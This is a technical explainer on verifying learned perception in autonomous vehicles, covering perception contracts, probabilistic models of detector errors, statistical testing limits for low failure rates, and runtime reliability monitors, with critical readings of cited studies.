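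The detector's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. The assumptions that the road is dry and that there is no fog belong to D, the domain assumptions, because nothing in the car can make them true. If one of them is false, the component whose contract depends on it no longer has to meet its guarantee. In fog, the detector can miss a pedestrian and the car can hit them without any component breaking its contract.

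Engineers can also work back from the system's requirement to the detector's. The delays and the braking distance use up 18 of the 20 metres, so the detector's error could be as large as 2 metres. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, Pacti, that derives a perception contract this way from the system and controller contracts. They also describe a method that analyses the system without the network and generates the weakest sufficient assumption about the network's outputs, which allows every sequence that would keep the system safe. For the earlier car, which had 18 frames and needed one detection, it would allow every sequence except 18 misses.

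### Contracts that relate the true state to the reported one

The detector's contract is written in terms of distances rather than pixels. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, explains why engineers should treat the camera and the network as one component. A contract for the network alone would have to cover every possible image, whereas a contract for the combined component only has to compare the reported distance to the lane's centre with the true distance, which engineers can measure in a simulator or on an instrumented test track.

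Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and others developed this idea into perception contracts. Let x be the true state, such as the car's speed and distance from the pedestrian, and let e stand for conditions such as light and weather. The camera and network together produce a reading h(x, e). The controller g turns a reading into a command, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states in which the system must remain, such as those from which the car can still stop. A perception contract M assigns to each true state a set of allowed readings and has to meet two conditions:

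Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every condition e

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every reading y in M(x)

Conformance means that the network produces only readings the contract allows, and correctness means that the system stays safe under every one of those readings. Allowing more readings makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. A contract that allows any reading is easy to conform to but doesn't keep the car safe. Allowing only the exact distance would keep the car safe, but no network conforms to that contract.

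The allowed error can vary from one situation to another. In the braking example, the car is safe if every reading taken between 16.6 and 18 metres from the pedestrian is 20 metres or less, because each approach contains one frame in that range. Further away, the detector can report any distance without causing a collision, although a large underestimate would make the car brake too early.

To build a contract from data, engineers run the system in many conditions and record pairs of true states and readings. They then choose a flexible form for M, such as a decision tree or a separate linear formula for each region of states. A program searches for the version of M that contains as many recorded readings as possible while always satisfying correctness. Engineers prove correctness by analyzing the controller's code or the states the system can reach. Finally, they check conformance on new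 samples. Hsieh did this in simulation for a lane-keeping vehicle, a farm robot that follows rows of corn and a formation of drones.

Only correctness has a proof. Conformance is estimated from samples, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those sampled. If no recording includes a construction worker, a 99% conformance rate does not measure how the network handles them.

Engineers can use the same method to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They start with a wide range of conditions, try to construct a contract, and narrow the range until they succeed. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied a method of this kind to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. It identified a low sun as one condition that could make the system unsafe.

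### Correcting readings while the car drives

A car can't use a contract directly to raise an alarm during a drive, because looking up M(x) requires the true distance, which the car doesn't know. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse, starting from a reading y and finding every true state that could have produced it. The method then selects the riskiest of these states in R and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce in that state. If the network reports a vehicle 20 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 22 metres, the controller receives 14.

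The corrected system provably stays in R if the network conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect readings, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already proposed the principle of estimating the possible error from the reading alone.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA, where a car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect readings, the car was safe in all 54. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies and left its lane or hit the vehicle in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to complete them.

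Miao and colleagues trained a small second network on 80% of about 5,000 recorded pairs to estimate the range of true states that could have produced a given reading. In scenarios outside its training data, this range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires 100%, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to this shortfall.

The detailed results suggest that the controller mattered too. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception and correction. The true state was outside the range about one time in eleven, so such errors probably also occurred in many of the drives that ended safely, and some controllers apparently recover from them better than others.

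The method also handles inaccurate distances better than missed pedestrians. If the detector reports nobody, the road could be empty, or the detector could have missed a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The riskiest possibility is always the missed pedestrian, so a car that followed the rule strictly would brake on every empty road. Engineers can avoid this only by taking into account how likely a miss is.

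### Turning a confusion matrix into a Markov model

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of input. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 90% of frames that contain one and in 0.1% of frames that don't. The car brakes after one detection and keeps braking, and the pedestrian comes into view so late that only four frames are available. The car is then always in one of two states, with these chances of moving between them at each frame:

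| | Next: still driving | Next: braking |
|---|---|---|
| Now: still driving | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Now: braking | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The chance that the car is still driving after four frames is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. For an empty road, engineers replace 0.9 with 0.001 and 0.1 with 0.999. The chance that the car brakes for nothing within a minute (600 frames) is then 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%. The model converts the detector's two error rates into probabilities for the two hazards, failing to brake and ghost braking.

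*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a general procedure. For every state of the car and every label the classifier might produce, a program looks up where the controller would send the car. It then adds the probability of that label to the corresponding transition. Existing probabilistic model checkers can calculate the chance that the resulting chain meets a requirement on the whole drive.

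In the example, the car must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. When a pedestrian is there, the classifier labels the scene "pedestrian" in 10 of 15 cases, "object" in 2 and "empty" in 3. The controller treats every label as correct, so the car slows down for "pedestrian" or "object" and speeds up for "empty". A car that starts at the highest speed has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It therefore needs nine labels in a row that aren't "empty", followed by "pedestrian". The chance of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%.

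A controller that kept slowing down after one "pedestrian" label would do much better with the same classifier. It would need that label to come before the first "empty" one, which happens in about 10 of 13 cases, or 77%. The car's safety therefore depends on more than the classifier's error rates. Badithela and colleagues also find that maximising either precision or recall fails to satisfy all the car's requirements, since higher recall makes the car stop more often for pedestrians but also for empty pavements.

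*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network assigns the aircraft's sideways position to one of five bands, and it chose the right band for 62% of 11,108 images. The errors were worse in the most dangerous positions. When the aircraft was in the outermost band on one side, the network placed it in the correct band only 25% of the time and in the centre band 38% of the time. A controller that relied on the network would not correct the aircraft's position when the network placed it in the centre band. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences between bands, but the Markov model does, because it uses a separate error rate for each band.

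### Intervals for uncertain error rates

An error rate measured on a sample is uncertain. If the detector in the two-state example missed 10 pedestrians in 100 test frames, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 4.9% to 17.6%. The corresponding interval for the chance of a collision would run from 1 in 170,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If the detector instead missed 1,000 pedestrians in 10,000 frames, the upper limit on the chance of a collision would fall to about 1 in 8,000.

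Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build whole models out of such intervals. They divide the possible true states and readings into small ranges, count how often each reading occurs in each state and calculate an interval for each frequency. The model checker then assumes the worst value in every interval. The result is a guarantee with two probabilities, one inside the other:

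P( P(a drive meets the requirement) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

Here β is the permitted chance that a drive goes wrong, and α is the chance that the data were misleading. In the two-state example, α is 5% and β is about 1 in 1,000.

Peper and colleagues also estimate whether the guarantee carries over to a new place. Engineers collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. Suppose the interval for the detector's miss rate in the first city is 4.9% to 17.6%, and the detector misses 12 of 60 pedestrians in a second city. If engineers consider all miss rates equally likely before seeing the second city's data, there is about a 27% chance that the true rate there lies inside the first city's interval, so the first city's guarantee is of little use in the second. A low probability doesn't prove that the car is unsafe there, since the calculation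 measures only whether the old model still applies. Peper and colleagues report that the calculation reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones in two simulated case studies.

Combining the results for many states is harder. For the new environment, Peper and colleagues recommend using the median confidence over all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But as many as half the states can then have a lower confidence, possibly including the rare ones in which a pedestrian is close. When calculating the intervals, they also divide α among the possible readings in one state but not among the states. Their main example has 1,073 states. If each had a 5% chance of a wrong interval, about 54 states would have one on average, so the confidence that the whole model is right could be far below 95%.

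Some errors never occur in the data. After 100 frames without a miss, the interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 3.6%, so the data don't show whether the detector can miss anyone. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), verification is harder when intervals include zero. The paper presents algorithms that handle models with such intervals and a much wider class of requirements on the order of events.

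None of these intervals allows for runs of misses, because Peper and colleagues model the environment as a fresh random draw at each step. Suppose the detector still misses pedestrians in 10% of frames but its misses last five frames on average. The chance of missing all four frames is then 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 5%. That is more than 50 times the upper limit from the interval model, and more single-frame data would not reveal it. Engineers can add the previous frame's result to the state, but they then need recordings of frame sequences to estimate the probabilities.

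### ScenicProver: combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence into one bound. Engineers describe the traffic situations, the components and their contracts. They can then support each contract with a formal proof, simulation tests or an explicit assumption. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the formal proofs. If a component changes, engineers need new evidence only for the contracts that the change affects, which is useful when a team often retrains its networks.

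In the braking example, a car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each measure the distance, and the car uses the median of the three. The imaginary manufacturers guarantee accuracy to within 0.1 metres for the radar when the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and for the laser when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

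The median lets the car use the camera safely whenever both guarantees apply. If the radar gives 20.05 metres, the laser 19.95 and the camera 60, the median is 20.05. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so two accurate sensors are enough to keep the result accurate. Vin and colleagues prove this in Lean, so they don't have to simulate the 35% of situations that the guarantees cover. They spend the whole eight-hour simulation budget on the rest:

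| Contract | Evidence | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| The controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Lean proof | 100% |
| The speedometer is accurate | Assumption | 100% |
| The distance is accurate where radar and laser have guarantees | Lean proof from the assumed guarantees | 100% |
| The distance is accurate elsewhere | 4,177 simulations | 93.34% |
| The brakes slow the car as specified | Assumption | 99% |

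The tool counts the situations covered by the guarantees as successes and combines them with the simulation results. Across all situations, the probability of an accurate distance is then at least 95.59%. To include the brakes, the tool adds their 1% chance of failure to the 4.41% for distance and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a final bound of 94.59%. Adding the chances of failure is valid however the failures are related, but each uncertain contract lowers the bound. Ten contracts at 99% each would support a bound of only 90%. The distance and braking results each have 99.9% confidence, and the tool treats them as independent evidence, so the confidence in the final bound is 0.999², or 99.8%.

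Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of testing gave a bound of 91.55%. Vin and colleagues report that the combined analysis surpassed this after 15 minutes. Their appendix shows that in both versions, the simulations test only whether the distance is accurate, and the tool adds the same proofs and assumptions for the rest. The comparison is therefore narrower than the one they describe, which is with testing the whole system. A test of the whole car would check whether it ever came within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead. Many distance errors slightly above 0.1 metres wouldn't cause that, so such a test might well have given a higher bound than either analysis.

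The two results also conflict. When the simulations covered all situations, the distance was accurate in 93.9% of 3,594 valid runs, but the combined analysis gives a lower bound of 95.59% for the same contract in the same situations. With so many runs, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated radar or laser may have broken its assumed guarantee, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. The combined analysis couldn't have detected a false guarantee, because it skipped the simulations in which the guarantee applied.

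A second case study, in which a drone flies along a wall in wind, does compare the method with testing the whole system. After eight hours, the combined analysis gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for whole-system testing, both at 99.9% confidence. Neither recorded a violation. The combined analysis did better because it didn't have to simulate the 53% of situations that proofs and assumptions cover, which roughly doubles the number of successes the tool can count. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, but used Claude Code for the drone proofs, which took a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs, so it would reject an invalid proof from Claude Code.

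The simulated camera in the braking example adds a little random noise to the true distance, without a neural network processing images. It therefore can't miss a vehicle or misclassify it as background. Vin and colleagues state that their results hold only for the simulated system and leave its differences from the real world to future work.

### Assumptions that nobody states

To find out which assumptions researchers actually write down, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of physical systems run by software. From these papers, which appeared between 2014 and 2024, they extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They express the role of assumptions in a formula that resembles the relation between D, S and R:

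guarantee proved for the model + assumptions true of the real system → guarantee true of the real system

They gave each assumption one or more tags:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model | 53.8% |
| The surroundings, people, faults and supporting tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

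Safety was the most common guarantee, but safety guarantees came with stated assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance did. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

The percentages alone don't prove this, because a paper about a system without a camera has no reason to make assumptions about perception. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some papers include perception within a larger model, and they tagged those cases as modelling assumptions. A better measure would be the share of papers on systems with learned perception that specify how accurate the perception has to be.

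Such an assumption can be precise. One of their examples guarantees safety only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. SMIRK's limit of one miss in five frames has the same form, except that SMIRK only has to meet it in 99% of sequences. Engineers can test an assumption like this on recordings. While the system runs, they can monitor dropped measurements more easily than missed pedestrians, because the car would need a second way of knowing that someone was there.

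### Networks that turn images into driving commands

Some driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers often train such end-to-end networks to imitate human drivers or to maximise a reward in a simulator. Miao and colleagues object that these methods don't limit perception errors, which restricts the safety they can guarantee. An end-to-end network may not output a distance or a list of pedestrians, in which case the detector's contract has no output to apply to.

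Engineers can still write a contract for the camera, the network and the decision together. It assigns allowed commands to each true state, rather than allowed readings. For example, it could require full braking until the car stops when the car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing in the lane within 17 metres. With the brakes and frame rate used above, the car would stop about 0.4 metres short of the pedestrian. Testers can check this in a simulator or with a dummy on a test track.

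A single contract for an end-to-end network supports a weaker argument than separate contracts for a detector and a controller. Engineers can prove that a hand-written controller brakes at every reported distance of 20 metres or less, so only the detector's guarantee depends on samples. For an end-to-end network, the guarantee about braking also depends on samples, and engineers have to test the whole contract again after retraining.

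Failures are also harder to explain if a network outputs only a brake command, because engineers can't tell from the record whether it missed a pedestrian or detected one and predicted the wrong path. In the Tempe case, by contrast, investigators could reconstruct the car's changing classifications and predicted paths, and Uber could correct the part that discarded past positions.

Developers can keep some of this information by training the network to also output detected pedestrians or a planned path. They can then set a maximum miss rate for the additional output and test whether the network meets it. But that doesn't guarantee safe driving, because the network may report a pedestrian correctly and still give an unsafe driving command. A requirement has to connect the two outputs, such as "Whenever the network reports a pedestrian in the lane within 20 metres, it commands full braking."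 A program can check this on every frame without knowing the true distance, but it won't detect a pedestrian the network fails to report.

A separate checking layer can provide a stronger guarantee. In ScenicProver's braking example, an ordinary throttle controller drives the car, and a safety filter replaces its command with full braking when the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues prove a contract for the filter and require nothing from the throttle controller, so an end-to-end network could replace the controller without affecting the proof about braking commands. Steering would need its own rules, since a filter that only brakes can't stop the network from swerving towards someone on the pavement.

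The filter still needs to measure the distance to the pedestrian. If it uses its own learned detector, engineers need a contract for that detector too, which raises the same questions about missed pedestrians and the conditions in the samples. The filter could use radar alone, but this would cause more ghost braking. If it shares a camera with the driving network, one fault can disable both.

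## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate?

To support a claimed failure rate of one in N with 95% confidence, testers need about 3N independent trials without a failure. For a pedestrian detector, a trial is one encounter with a pedestrian, so about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure can support a rate of one in 1,000. Testing alone can't support the far lower rates that aviation demands. Several methods reduce the amount of testing needed, but each relies on an assumption that engineers have to justify separately.

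### The sample-size rule

Suppose a detector fails in a share p of encounters, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a detector that fails at rate p or worse to have at most a 5% chance of doing this:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻³ this gives 2,995 encounters, and for p = 10⁻⁴ it gives 29,956. When p is small, the number is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

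The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A detector that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to meet the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to meet the limit before the test.

Each failure raises the number of encounters needed:

| Failures observed | Encounters needed for 10⁻³ | Encounters needed for 10⁻⁴ |
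|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 105,000 |

The team has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 2,995 encounters but extends the test to about 4,700 if it sees one failure. A detector that fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻³ can then pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 encounters or one in about 4,700, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

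The shortest test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a failure. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that a test needs 19,439 samples, allowing up to 12 failures, to give such a detector an 80% chance of passing.

### Why a trial is an encounter and not a frame

The rule assumes independent trials, and consecutive frames of the same pedestrian aren't independent. In the earlier braking example, each approach had 18 usable frames, so 2,995 frames cover about 166 approaches. If the detector finds a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, those frames provide about 166 independent results. With no failures, they support an upper limit of 1.8% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

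Testers can still work with single images if they take one from each encounter. Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow them to pick the frame at a fixed distance or at random, but not based on what the sensors reported. A team that collected frames whenever the system estimated that an obstacle was near would leave out the obstacles the system did not detect.

Separate encounters can also share a cause of failure. SMIRK's verification images contained more than 150,000 pedestrians, but these were all instances of just three human figures, so they amount to a sample of three for judging how well the detector works on different people. Real encounters on one street on one foggy morning are similarly limited because they share the same location and weather.

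Assessors who can't establish that test results are independent can allow for dependence between them. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat both the failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another as unknowns.

### Errors in the reference labels

Label errors that hardly matter at a miss rate of 5% can outnumber the real misses at a rate of one in 10,000. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and testers run 30,000 encounters. They should expect no misses, but if one label in 1,000 marks a statue or a poster as a pedestrian, they may record 30 false misses when the detector correctly ignores those objects.

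Testers can correct these errors by looking at the 30 images. Unrecorded misses are harder to find, because nobody reviews encounters in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. An annotator and a detector may both overlook someone in dark clothing against a dark hedge, and the test then records no miss. If the labels reveal only half of the detector's real misses, 2,995 encounters without a recorded miss support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The team would need nearly 6,000 such encounters to support 0.1%.

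To estimate how many misses the labels hide, the team needs another source of truth, such as lidar recordings or staged encounters in which it knows where everyone stood. A simulator provides exact positions, but only for the people it simulates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as simulated testing becomes cheap, confidence is limited less by the number of tests than by doubts about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is right.

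### The limits of testing for very low rates

Civil aviation requires certain critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure for any one system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

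Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to verify a tenth of that rate, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure would still be weak statistical evidence.

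They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend held. The most frequent bugs appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

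t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another equally long run without failure is therefore one half, so an observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, is the standard reference for driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates its main calculations. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars are 20% safer than people, confirming that they are safer at all takes about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

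Despite these calculations, the reliability of some safety-critical programs may still be measurable. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. The limit varies with the system, the evidence and the budget.

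The unit in which a failure rate is claimed matters most for braking. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs and can process each one quickly. A car that meets a pedestrian in its lane once every 1,000 km would have to drive about 30 million km to collect 29,956 encounters. A simulator that takes ten seconds per encounter could run them all in about 83 hours.

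Splitting the claim into parts that are tested separately also reduces the testing needed. To show fewer than one collision per million kilometres with 90% confidence, a team that tests the whole car needs 2.3 million km without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead split this limit into one obstacle per 1,000 km and one failed detection per 1,000 obstacles, and test each in its own study. If both true rates are half their limits, a study of 19,439 detection samples and a study of about as many kilometres of road each have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below its limit. The argument holds only if the obstacles in the detection samples are like those on the road.

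### Weighting results by the operational profile

A test set rarely contains conditions in the same proportions as the car meets them. Testers may collect extra data in fog, for example, because a representative set would contain too little. They can correct for this by weighting the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in use.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this weighting to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. For each cell, they estimate how likely an input is to fall there and how often the network gives a wrong answer within it. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum:

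failure rate = Σ (chance of an input in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

A detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog misses about 0.2% overall if 2% of encounters happen in fog, but nearly 1.6% if 30% do. An error in the profile can therefore matter as much as an error in the test. The method attaches a confidence level to the result to account for uncertainty in its estimates.

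With this approach, testers learn about images near the ones they have by examining many small variations of each. But it assumes that every input in a cell has the same correct answer and that the cells cover actual use. Testers can't cover every cell for a camera, because images have too many pixel values. If the collected images contain no construction workers, the estimated profile will probably give them almost no weight, and robustness around other pedestrians is little evidence of how the component will handle them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrated their prototype only on simplified cases.

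### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which assessors can seldom justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only the parts of the prior they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

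In their study of road testing, Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask for two things. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and is certain that the rate isn't below some tiny limit, such as 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because tyres and engines fail too. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

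This worst case assigns all the belief that the car is good to a failure rate exactly at the goal, ε, and all the doubt to a rate just above the claimed bound, p, where testing is least likely to expose a bad car. The result covers only claims weaker than the goal. No amount of testing can support a rate below ε, because the assessor never claimed to know anything about such rates.

If p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundredth of that, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million.

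The test needs fewer miles almost entirely because it starts from 90% prior confidence. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% moves the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the test only has to roughly double them. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing the 69 million miles without a death, so the test is weak evidence for anyone who doubts the initial 90%.

A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the same formula extended to include failures. Under the prior that is now least favourable, a good car is so safe that it would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The new figure depends on the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which had little effect on the earlier one.

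Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems turned out to be free of serious faults. This is plausible for a programmed emergency brake that acts on radar. Engineers have no comparable way to verify a learned pedestrian detector, so a 90% prior for the detector alone would be hard to defend.

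### Making rare failures common in simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in dark clothes stepping out in fog. The detector misses 10% of these people and nobody else, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁴. In 30,000 ordinary simulations, testers would expect three failures, too few for a precise estimate.

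They instead devote half of 2,000 simulations to these difficult encounters and see about 100 failures. They weight each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because the simulations include these encounters 500 times as often as they would normally occur. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would take about a million simulations to be as precise.

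The estimate can be too low if there are failures that the team didn't anticipate. Say the detector also misses 10% of people in reflective vests in daylight, who make up another one in 1,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the other 1,000 simulations have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure, so the team will probably report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

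Cross-entropy methods reduce this risk by using early results to guide later sampling, but they can still concentrate on one kind of failure and overlook another. A search such as Bennaceur and colleagues' also finds failures, but the share of its scenarios that fail isn't a failure rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that accelerated testing methods typically need detailed data or validated simulation models. If simulated fog is easier to see through than real fog, for example, faster sampling makes the estimated failure rate more precise but doesn't correct the error caused by the simulation.

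### What retraining does to earlier results

Littlewood and Strigini explain that changing an ordinary program, even to fix a bug, weakens the evidence from earlier tests because the change can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be. Retraining changes many weights at once, so a detector that learns to find children in fog may stop finding cyclists in the rain. Without evidence that the old version's results apply to the retrained one, the count of successful encounters restarts at zero.

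Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate what such evidence would be worth. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and met the target described above. The company is confident, to a degree φ, that Version B is no worse:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, Version B needs more miles than Version A did from scratch, because the assessor started with a direct 90% belief that Version A met the goal but knows about Version B only by comparison with Version A. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city.

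Detector tests are easier to repeat than road miles because a team can run each new version on recorded encounters, but reusing the recordings weakens them as evidence. If engineers study the failures and train on them, the recordings are no longer independent of the detector. Even if engineers see only the final result, repeated attempts raise the chance that a version passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that all fail at a rate of exactly 10⁻³, each on 2,995 new encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team would need 5,989 encounters for each version.

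### Monitors that check the detector in use

A runtime monitor estimates during a drive whether the detector's output is reliable, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver if it isn't. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a monitor made of fuzzy rules, which can apply to a situation to varying degrees. Each rule has a typical example, such as a clear city street in daytime with a certain image contrast, and predicts whether the detector will miss something in similar conditions. People can read the rules, and the monitor can keep learning when engineers retrain the detector.

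*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests the idea with YOLOv5x6, a relative of SMIRK's detector, on 8,753 images from the public driving collection BDD100k. The monitor learned from 6,127 images and formed ten groups of conditions. It classed two as unreliable, a poorly lit city street on a clear night and a certain kind of overcast city street by day. Excluding both left 87% of the 2,626 validation images, on which the researchers compared the monitor with four others. These are the results for hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead:

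| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught (% of images) | Hazardous misses not caught (% of images) | Needless alarms (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The researchers claim in the abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it caught no hazardous misses. Its advantage is its low rate of needless alarms, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would do even better on that measure. The researchers attribute the low safety gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions. But in the remaining conditions, the detector missed at least one object in about 40% of images, and the fuzzy monitor flagged only about 4% of those images.

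The comparison is also less exact than it appears in the table. The first two columns should add up to the same total in every row, since each row is supposed to use the same detector and images, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The fuzzy monitor's 0.50% is only about 11 images.

A monitor needs its own limits on both misses and false alarms. If a detector fails in 1% of encounters and the system is allowed to fail in at most 0.1%, the monitor must catch at least 90% of the detector's failures in time for the car to respond. At ten frames a second, false alarms on 3.2% of images would average about one every three seconds, and the neural network in the table would interrupt the car almost constantly.

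A monitor is harder to test when the detector it checks rarely fails. By the sample-size rule, showing that a monitor catches 90% of failures takes 29 detector failures, all of them caught. A detector that fails in 1% of encounters needs about 2,900 encounters to produce 29 failures, and one that fails in 0.01% needs about 290,000. Testers can create failures artificially, but a monitor that detects added blur may not detect an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. The National Academies explain that networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires, so a new object that differs in some other feature may not register as new.

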